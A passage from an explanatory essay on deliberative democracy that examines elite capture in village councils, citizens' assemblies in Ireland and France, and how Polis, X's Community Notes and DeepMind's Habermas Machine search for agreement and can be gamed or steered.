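With so many measures, some would show a change by chance. Casey and colleagues therefore wrote down their hypotheses before the programme began, and fixed the exact measures before they analysed the final data. They show that without this plan they could have picked results to support either of two opposite conclusions, both wrong. After the grants had run out, they also gave the villages real tasks, such as deciding what to do with a tarpaulin. About 98 per cent of the villages held a meeting about it. Meetings were common in Sierra Leone's villages, and the programme did not change who had influence at them.

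India has gone further by reserving some village presidencies for women. Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy (2019), in *Deliberative Democracy in an Unequal World*, analysed transcripts of 100 village assemblies in the southern state of Tamil Nadu. They distinguished being heard from speaking, and used software to trace which topics people raised and whether the next speakers took them up. Villagers challenged officials and demanded information, so the assemblies were more than a formality. But women were less likely than men to speak, to set the topic or to get a relevant answer from an official. Where the presidency was reserved for a woman, women in the audience were more likely to be heard.

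Casey and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Indian quotas give women an office with real power over public money, while GoBifo encouraged villages to include women without challenging the chiefs. The Indian result also fits the evidence from São Tomé that it matters who runs the meeting.

### How a biased process can do little damage

Local leaders' influence need not do a village much harm. *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013) examined who received welfare benefits in Indonesia, partly through an experiment that varied local leaders' influence over the choice. People in formal posts and their relatives were more likely to receive some benefits than equally poor neighbours, while informal leaders were less likely to. Yet the researchers estimated that removing this favouritism would raise the welfare gain from the programmes by less than 1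 per cent.

The estimated harm is small mostly because officials and their relatives made up at most 15 per cent of the population, were at most about 8 percentage points more likely to receive a benefit, and were only about 9 per cent richer than other people. In a village of 1,000 households, up to 150 such households would take at most about 12 places that should have gone to others, who would on average have been only slightly poorer. The same favouritism would do far more harm where leaders were ten times as rich as their neighbours. The estimate also leaves out the resentment that favouritism causes.

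This helps reconcile the village studies. Leaders in Afghanistan could influence the choice of a project without making the average project worse, just as officials in Indonesia could favour relatives without much effect on poverty. Welfare payments also go to many households, so one undeserving recipient makes little difference, while a village that builds a well in the wrong place may not have another.

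The contrast between the general projects in Indonesia and the projects in Afghanistan has several possible causes. Olken studied only 49 villages and could have missed a moderate effect. Beath and colleagues point out that Indonesian villages had recently gained elected councils and more accountable heads, so their leaders may have had to respect villagers' wishes even in a meeting. Indonesian villagers also expected another round of money and could promise the losers a turn, while Afghan villagers could not count on another round. If this last explanation is right, informal bargaining is less risky in a standing body than in one that meets for a single decision.

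### Drawing members by lot

A citizens' assembly usually has between 50 and 200 members. The organisers contact people at random, by letter, by telephone or in person, and ask whether they would serve. They then select from the volunteers so that the assembly matches the population in age, sex, region and often education. Members meet over several weekends, usually for pay or expenses. They hear experts and campaigners, discuss the evidence in groups of about eight with a trained facilitator, draft or amend recommendations, and vote on them, often in secret. Recommendations normally pass by majority vote.

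Choosing members by lottery makes a citizens' assembly very difficult to pack. A faction with 1 per cent of the population could fill a sparsely attended village meeting. In a random assembly of 99 it could expect one seat, and would get five or more only about once in 300 draws. A lottery is less reliable on close questions. A view held by 55 per cent of the public would be in the minority in about one random assembly in six, so an assembly that splits 52 to 47 is poor evidence of what the public would think.

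Most people invited by lottery decline to serve, which can make the volunteers much less representative of the public. If 30 per cent of the public were keen on politics, and one in ten of them accepted the invitation but only one in 50 of the others did, keen people would make up 68 per cent of the volunteers. Selecting volunteers to match the public by age and sex would not correct this unless the organisers also asked about interest in politics.

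Educated and confident members might still dominate the discussion. *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), by Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn, is the largest test of this. It used data from 21 Deliberative Polls, events at which a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts and then answer again. This gave 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. If advantaged members dominated, a group's average opinion should have moved towards the opinions that its richer, better-educated or male members held at the start. Groups did not regularly move in that direction, and the slight overall tendency was to move away from those members' opinions.

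This is good evidence that a well-run discussion does not simply spread the opinions of the privileged. It does not show that everyone speaks equally, since someone can talk a great deal and persuade nobody. Deliberative Polls have moderators and balanced briefing papers, and, as in Tanzania, participants answer in private and need not agree on anything. Fishkin invented the format, so he has some stake in its reputation. Members of an assembly have to write recommendations together, and a person who is good at drafting may gain influence that a questionnaire would not detect. Unlike Afghan villagers, who may depend on the headman for land or work, assembly members usually do not depend on one another for either.

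### Ireland's votes on abortion and on care

Ireland's assembly is the best-known success. The constitution had protected "the right to life of the unborn" since 1983, and politicians had avoided the subject of abortion for years. In 2016 parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a Supreme Court judge, Mary Laffoy. A polling company recruited the members at their homes to match the population in age, sex, class and region.

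Over five weekends, members heard 25 experts, 17 campaign groups and recordings of six women who had faced a decision about abortion. In April 2017 they voted by secret ballot, in stages. First, 87 per cent voted against keeping the constitutional clause as it stood. Then 56 per cent chose to replace or amend it rather than delete it, and 57 per cent wanted the new text to let parliament make the law. In the last stage, 64 per cent favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason, at least early in pregnancy. Dividing the question let members who disagreed about abortion agree that the clause should not stay as it was.

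A parliamentary committee then examined the recommendations and also supported change. In May 2018, 66.4 per cent of voters approved replacing the clause with one that allows parliament to regulate abortion. The government had already published plans to permit abortion for any reason up to 12 weeks of pregnancy.

The assembly's 64 per cent was close to the voters' 66.4, which suggests that nobody had steered the members towards a position the public would reject, though the two questions were not the same. The similarity does not show that the assembly changed the public's mind. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote. The assembly probably mattered more to politicians, who learned that a far-reaching proposal could win and were able to say that citizens had asked for it.

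In early 2018 the organisers removed seven replacement members because a recruiter had found them through personal contacts. The seven had joined after the votes on abortion, so they could not have affected the results. The case shows that whoever runs the lottery needs as much oversight as a chair who declares consensus.

Other Irish referendums show that an assembly's support does not guarantee that voters will approve a proposal. An earlier convention, which mixed citizens with politicians, recommended both same-sex marriage and a lower minimum age for presidents. On the same day in 2015, voters approved same-sex marriage with 62 per cent in favour and rejected the lower age with 73 per cent against.

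In March 2024 the government lost two more referendums, which followed an assembly on gender equality. In the first, 67.7 per cent of voters opposed extending the constitution's idea of the family to "durable relationships". In the second, 73.9 per cent opposed replacing a passage about women's duties in the home with one about care within families.

The government had changed what the assembly asked for. Members wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care at home and in the wider community. The government's wording committed the state only to "strive" to support care within families, and some disability campaigners opposed it as too weak. Voters might have rejected the original wording too. The campaign was short, and turnout was only 44 per cent, compared with 64 per cent in 2018. But the public never voted on the assembly's proposal, so the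 defeat was not simply a public verdict against the assembly.

### The fate of France's 149 proposals

President Emmanuel Macron set up the French climate convention after the yellow vest protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. Its 150 members, whom the organisers found by dialling random telephone numbers, met from October 2019 to June 2020. Their task was to find ways to cut French emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Macron promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations.

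The members divided into five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production. Each group wrote proposals on its subject with help from experts and lawyers, and the whole convention then voted on them, mostly in bundles. It adopted 149 and rejected only one, a 28-hour working week. About 30 people therefore did most of the work on each subject, and the rest approved it. Any assembly with a wide agenda will probably have to divide its work this way, as the IETF does.

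Macron immediately rejected three proposals: a tax on dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways, and a change to the preamble of the constitution. He said he accepted the other 146, but ministries and parliament scaled back many of them.

| What the convention proposed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ending domestic flights where a train takes less than four hours | Parliament set the limit at two and a half hours |
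| A tax on cars heavier than 1,400 kg | The tax started at 1,800 kg |
| Writing environmental protection into Article 1 of the constitution | The two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording, and no referendum took place |

The number of proposals counted as adopted depends on how one treats such cases. In March 2021, before the main climate law had passed, the environmental news site Reporterre judged that 10 per cent of the proposals had survived unchanged, 37 per cent in altered or weaker form, and 53 per cent not at all. The government said it was carrying out about 100. The convention's members gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had followed their proposals.

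A watered-down proposal is not always a failure, because elected politicians had to balance a budget, win a majority in parliament and stand for election, and the convention did not. Macron's mistake was to promise not to filter the convention's proposals. A later French convention on the end of life, with 184 members, was given no such promise. In 2023 about three-quarters of its members favoured allowing some form of assisted dying, and in May 2025 the National Assembly passed a bill at first reading to allow it.

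### Who sets the question

Critics argue that drawing members by lot only moves capture elsewhere. A faction that cannot choose the members can still try to influence whoever writes the question, picks the experts and decides which recommendations to adopt. The Afghan councils did something similar when they filled the list with leaders' favourites.

The question put to an assembly limits what it can recommend. The French members could discuss how to cut emissions by 40 per cent, but the target was already set. In Ireland, parliament chose all the assembly's subjects. An elected government has a good claim to decide what it wants advice about, but it can also use an assembly to postpone a difficult decision, or keep awkward subjects off an assembly's agenda.

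One remedy is to let citizens choose the subjects as well. Since 2019 the German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent council of 24 citizens, drawn from former assembly members, which decides what the next assembly will discuss. This gives the organisers and the government less control over the agenda. The regional parliament must respond to the assembly's recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any. The region has only about 80,000 people, so its experience may not transfer to a large country.

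Control over experts is harder to judge from outside. Opponents of abortion complained that Ireland's assembly heard too many speakers on the other side. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, who observed the French convention, concluded in *"Co-construction" in Deliberative Democracy* (2022) that the organisers and experts contributed a good deal, but that members kept their freedom of choice. They also found that the method produced agreement among the members but won little support from the wider public. Observers in the room can notice pressure that a transcript would not show, but they cannot know what the members would have proposed after hearing different experts.

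Organisers can reduce the risk by putting known opponents on the committee that selects the speakers, publishing all the evidence, and letting members call their own witnesses. They still have to judge how much time to give each side. If 95 per cent of specialists agree, giving each side half the time misleads members about the state of knowledge, but giving the minority a single speaker invites accusations of bias.

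Selective adoption is the most common complaint and the least like capture, because a government that ignores an assembly shows that its decisions were only advice, without taking control of them. It is a more serious abuse to adopt the convenient proposals and present them as the people's choice while dropping the ones that made them acceptable to the members. For example, members might accept a carbon tax because the revenue goes back to poor households, and the government might then adopt the tax without the payments. Requiring the government to publish a reply to every recommendation, as the Belgian region does, makes this easier to spot. A referendum is a stronger check, but the government still writes the text, as Ireland's voters found in 2024.

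## Software that searches for agreement: Polis, Community Notes and the Habermas Machine

A citizens' assembly is limited to a few hundred people because its members have to be able to talk to each other. Three software systems look for agreement in other ways. Polis searches for short statements that opposing groups both support. Community Notes, on the social network X, determines whether a correction appears beneath a misleading post. The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, writes statements that a whole group might endorse. Polis and Community Notes favor options supported by people who usually disagree, even when another option has more supporters overall. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) call this approach bridging in *Bridging Systems*.

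| System | What participants do | What the software computes | Who controls the settings | What the result binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polis | Vote on short statements and add their own | Groups of people who vote alike, and statements every group supports | Whoever runs the consultation, within limits set by Polis's developers | Nothing, unless a government has promised to act |
| Community Notes | Write notes and rate other people's | A helpfulness score for each note | X | Whether the note appears; the post stays up either way |
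| Habermas Machine | Write opinions, rank drafts and criticise them | Draft statements, and how each member would rank them | Whoever runs the session | Nothing |

### Statements that every group supports

The person or body running a Polis consultation, called the convener, starts with some statements on the subject. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters but cannot reply to anyone else's. Gelauff (2026) studied 119 of these consultations in *It Takes Three to Converse*. The median one had 332 participants and 128 statements, and a typical first visit lasted about four minutes.

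Polis places participants who vote alike close together on a map and divides them into two to five groups. It then looks for statements likely to win approval both inside and outside any given group, which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls "group informed consensus". Roughly, it scores each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees. Suppose 90 per cent of a group of 800 support a statement, but only 20 per cent of a group of 200 do. The statement has 76 per cent support overall and scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement with 60 per cent support in both groups scores 0.36, so it ranks higher even though fewer people support it.

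### Uber in Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis was a consultation in Taiwan in the summer of 2015 on whether UberX, which carried passengers in private cars, should obey the same laws as taxis. Volunteers from a civic technology group called g0v ran it with the government's support, as part of a process called vTaiwan. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, describes the Uber case as vTaiwan's first test. On the consultation page, vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客*, the organisers explained that they were not counting how many people held each opinion, and that many people with the same opinion would appear as a single point. They planned to ask the transport ministry to respond.

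Participants split into two groups of similar size, one of which wanted the authorities to cancel Uber's company registration. Uber published its own analysis of more than 30,000 interactions, which found that most participants wanted new rules that would regulate the trade fairly and protect everyone involved. They disagreed more about safety. Of the participants who had used Uber, 81 per cent agreed with a statement about its safety, compared with 34 per cent of those who hadn't. Transport researchers were among those who discussed the subject at a public meeting on 27 August, according to the transcript on archive.tw (2015).

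The following May the government promised to turn the points of agreement into rules. Taxis could then take bookings through apps and no longer had to be yellow. But the dispute with Uber continued. *Uber's Taiwan Trauma* (FPRI, 2017) reports that the ministry argued the company was running a transport business while evading the rules and taxes for one, but that a court decided in November 2015 that the ministry could not ban it outright. In December 2016 the cabinet backed raising the maximum fine from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, which Uber called "a rushed decision, taken without consultation" (Fortune, 2016). Uber suspended its service in early 2017 and soon returned in partnership with rental-car firms. Two years later the ministry proposed new rules for those firms too. In *Service Continues*, Uber said that the ministry had shut the company and its drivers out of the consultation on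 those rules.

The Polis consultation influenced the rules for taxis more than it influenced Uber's legal position. Almost anyone can support fair regulation, but Uber and the taxi companies disagreed about what fairness required, and the ministry decided that question with fines.

vTaiwan went on to consider about two dozen other subjects, mostly to do with the internet, and many of these cases led to some government action. The Computational Democracy Project says that staff from the responsible agencies had to take part, but no agency had to adopt the result. After about 2018 the government relied more on a consultation platform of its own, and vTaiwan continued mainly as a volunteer project. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes its later consultation on regulating artificial intelligence, in which Polis found five groups. The organisers then held a meeting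 about the statements that had divided people most. This may be a better use of the software, since a meeting adds little on points that everyone already accepts.

### What the convener and the developers decide

Conveners have considerable influence over a Polis consultation. In Gelauff's data, they wrote a median of 23 statements before voting began. In about half of the consultations, other people could see a participant's statement only after the convener approved it, and participants never learned whether theirs had been approved. The convener also decides whom to invite. Unlike members of an assembly drawn by lot, participants are the people who heard about the consultation and were interested. Someone who clears their browser cookies can vote again, so false identities are a risk, as in token votes.

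The developers' choices are harder to notice. In consultations with many statements, the median participant voted on only 15 per cent of those available, so the software's selection matters. It favours statements that other people have agreed with. If two statements divide the groups equally, one with 30 agreements gets 961 times the weight of one with 30 disagreements. This spares participants from unpopular ideas, but it probably also makes the public look more inclined to agree than it is. A programming error switched this preference off between March 2025 and July 2026.

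The software also never looks for fewer than two groups, so it can report groups where none exist. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, the result matched the reported number in only 70 of 112 consultations. Neither number is necessarily wrong, because Polis starts each calculation from the previous one. It does not save the steps in between, so an outsider cannot reproduce the groups even with all the votes. Gelauff advises conveners to do their own analysis once voting has ended. This would be an improvement, though it would also let a convener who disliked the first result look for another.

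### How Community Notes scores a note

On X, volunteers called contributors propose short notes that correct or add context to a post. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the model that turns these ratings into a decision:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

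Here μ is the average rating across the system, i_u measures how generous the rater is, and i_n measures how helpful the note is. f_u and f_n are viewpoint scores for the rater and the note. If both have the same sign, the model predicts a higher rating. The software estimates all these values together from past ratings, without data on anyone's politics. It looks for the values that best fit those ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times heavier on i_n than on the viewpoint scores, so the model attributes support to a shared viewpoint where it can.

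X shows a note only if its i_n is at least 0.40, its viewpoint score is not too extreme, and it passes some other checks. X labels a note "not helpful" if its i_n is −0.08 or below, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Notes between these two thresholds need more ratings.

Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Eighty have a viewpoint score of 0.5 and the other 20 have a score of −0.5. The model would predict a rating of 0.3 from each person based only on the average rating and that person's generosity.

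| | Note backed by one camp | Note backed by both camps |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the larger camp | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the smaller camp | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Overall approval | 80% | 80% |
| The note's own term, i_n | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Result | Not shown | Shown |

The note's own term depends on how someone halfway between the camps would rate it. The first note gets 1 from one camp and 0 from the other, so its halfway rating is 0.5, only 0.2 above the expected rating. The second note gets 0.8 from both camps, which is 0.5 above the expected rating, and the penalty lowers this to 0.44. The penalty has a greater effect when there are few ratings, so with 25 ratings in the same proportions, the second note would score 0.33 and have to wait.

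*Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that this design was meant to stop a single ideological group from capturing the system. But X gives each person only one viewpoint score, so the model measures only one line of disagreement, usually between left and right. People on opposite sides of that line who share a prejudice about something else would look like a diverse group.

### Accurate notes that arrive late

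The notes that appear are mostly good. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by X's engineers Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), cites a study that found 97 per cent of a sample of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. It also cites estimates that a note reduces a post's further spread by 46 to 62 per cent.

Few notes are rated helpful, though. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share fell from 13.1 per cent in March 2024 to 8.2 per cent in May 2025. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) puts the share at 9 per cent and the average delay at 26 hours, by which time most people who will see the post have already seen it.

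Partisan disagreement is one reason proposed Community Notes go unpublished. The researcher Renée DiResta built a program to write notes about the 2026 American midterm elections. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), she recalls a false claim that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the governor and the police all disputed it, but none of the notes correcting it were published. NewsGuard, which monitors misinformation, found no note on 93.1 per cent of the false midterm posts it examined (Straits Times, *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026).

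The other reason is a lack of attention. Miller and colleagues say that a note needs about ten ratings to have any chance of being published, and that 54 per cent of the undecided notes have fewer. Laprevotte found that a third of the notes that failed only on the 0.40 threshold would have passed if they had received more ratings of the same quality, but many never received any more. Requests on Wikipedia expired in a similar way when nobody came to close them. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the ratings behind it are stronger than those behind several notes X has already published. In a test on past data, this would have added 35,945 notes, and randomly sampled raters liked them about as much as the notes that only X's method chose.

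Raters can also stop agreeing once a note appears. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 30.2 per cent of the notes X displayed between 2022 and 2024 later disappeared. After a note went up, raters who shared the writer's views became more favourable and raters with opposing views became more hostile. Some of these notes may have deserved removal, but Chuai and colleagues estimate that the hostile ratings contributed substantially to the disappearances. A note may therefore be more likely to stay up if its opponents haven't noticed it.

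### Manufactured agreement and organised blocking

Because the model infers viewpoints from past ratings, a group can give its accounts rating histories that make them look like opponents, then have them support the same note. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work for X, tested this in a simulation of the basic model, without X's other safeguards. Among notes with a score below the median, up to 10.7 per cent could have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten coordinated ratings. X has since added a safeguard that compares a note's score with its score from contributors whom the software asked to rate it. A group that chooses its own targets would need many more accounts to control that second score.

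Blocking a note takes less skill than getting one published, because a note fails if either camp withholds its support, and that failure benefits whoever posted the false claim. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated raters and found that a minority of 5 to 20 per cent could suppress the helpful notes it targeted. When about 12 per cent of raters consistently marked helpful notes down, even without coordinating, no helpful notes appeared. The filter that normally removes unreliable raters stopped working because this group was large enough to change what counted as reliable. The simulated raters were less varied than real ones, so these percentages are rough. But blocking is easier than publishing because of the rule that both camps must support a note, much as a high voting threshold makes a measure easier to block than to pass.

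There is less public evidence about real influence campaigns. The news site Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* lists an investigation of a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes. Neither simulation measures how often such operations succeed.

### When the platform writes the notes

Since September 2025, X has let people run AI programs that propose notes, which human contributors rate like any others. X also built its own program, which wrote 52 per cent of the notes shown in June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that the program's six accounts wrote 55 per cent in September, and argues that X has taken back much of the power it had given to its users.

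X's engineers reply that their program follows the same rules and uses the same public data feeds as everyone else's, and that only the raters decide what appears. They also think it reaches posts that people neglect, since 42 per cent of the posts with a helpful note have only notes written by AI. DiResta accepts that the raters are a real check, but points out that X can use its own models and data without paying for them. X's program drafted about 240,000 notes in June, far more than a volunteer could afford.

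By writing most of the notes, X influences which claims get corrected and how the corrections are worded. This isn't capture as long as independent raters can reject the notes, and they reject most of them. It would be more worrying if X avoided certain subjects. Elon Musk, who owns X, has spread some of the false election claims that NewsGuard counted. Nothing in these studies shows that the program spares his posts. Outsiders can still write notes on them, but those notes compete with thousands from X for raters' attention.

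### A statement written by a machine

Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *Science* in 2024. In their experiments, 5,734 people in Britain worked in small groups on questions of public policy. In the mediated sessions, each member wrote an opinion without talking to the others, and a language model combined the opinions into several draft statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the software chose among them by treating the predicted rankings as votes. Members then ranked the top drafts themselves and criticised the winner. The first model wrote new versions in response, and the members chose again.

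Some groups also had a human mediator, a fellow participant who wrote statements for the others. A little over 56 per cent of participants preferred the machine's statements, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). That lead is modest, and the human mediators were untrained, so the result doesn't show that the machine would do better than the facilitators of a citizens' assembly.

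Members' opinions moved closer together after a session with the machine, but not after they exchanged opinions without a mediator. Opinions tended to move towards the majority's side, so part of this change may be the minority giving way. However, the revised statements also took up dissenters' criticisms. Tessler and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiment with a group selected to represent the British public, but independent tests still seem to be scarce.

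*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine does not inform participants about the subject. If everyone in a group believes the same false claim, it can produce a clear and popular statement of that claim. Citizens' assemblies at least try to prevent this by hearing from experts.

Other critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought discussion should be steered towards consensus, and that a machine built to maximise agreement may make it harder for people to reason for themselves. Palomo Hernández adds that the choices of training data, what to maximise and how to combine rankings all reflect opinions about what discussion is for. These criticisms are fair if the machine's statement is treated as the purpose of a discussion, but they have less force if it is only a draft for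 people to argue about.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how X's language model Grok has, since February 2026, drafted some Community Notes and revised them after ratings and suggestions from contributors. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because participants in the Habermas Machine have to read, write and come back for each round. This saves people time, but they may not know what their representatives agreed to, or why.

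### Is agreement on a statement a decision?

Polis and the Habermas Machine produce something closer to a good opinion poll than to consensus as trade negotiators use the word, because nobody can block a statement. A Polis statement can come top even if a fifth of every group opposes it, and the software does not record whether those people dislike it mildly or could not live with it. Nobody has to answer their objections, whereas a chair at the IETF should. Somebody else still has to decide what to do about the result.

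*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests that a statement can prepare a group for a vote or a negotiation by recording where its members agree and where they still disagree. This is a sensible use, provided the disagreements are kept in the statement. A minister who receives only the points of agreement can choose almost any policy and cite public support for it.

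Community Notes does make decisions without an official's approval, probably because so little depends on each decision. The post stays up, the note is a sentence or two long, and X can remove the note an hour later. A rule that leaves most proposals undecided would be much harder to accept for a budget, where doing nothing also hurts people.

Bridging makes it harder for a large faction to win by numbers alone, so anyone who wants to control the result has more reason to manipulate the question, the list of participants or the software. The designers have responded mainly by making their systems open. X publishes the code and data behind Community Notes, and Polis is open source. Gelauff found the error in Polis by reading its code, and Selvam and Truong could test X's model because X had published it, but attackers can study the same material. Truong and colleagues could not run the same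 tests on the versions at Meta and TikTok, which do not share their data or code. Outsiders can still measure what Meta's system misses. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered 3 per cent of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

Contributors to Community Notes can inspect its rules, but X alone sets the threshold of 0.40 and decides who may rate notes. Contributors could copy the code and start again elsewhere, as Steem's users did when they left for Hive, but the posts that need correcting would still be on X.
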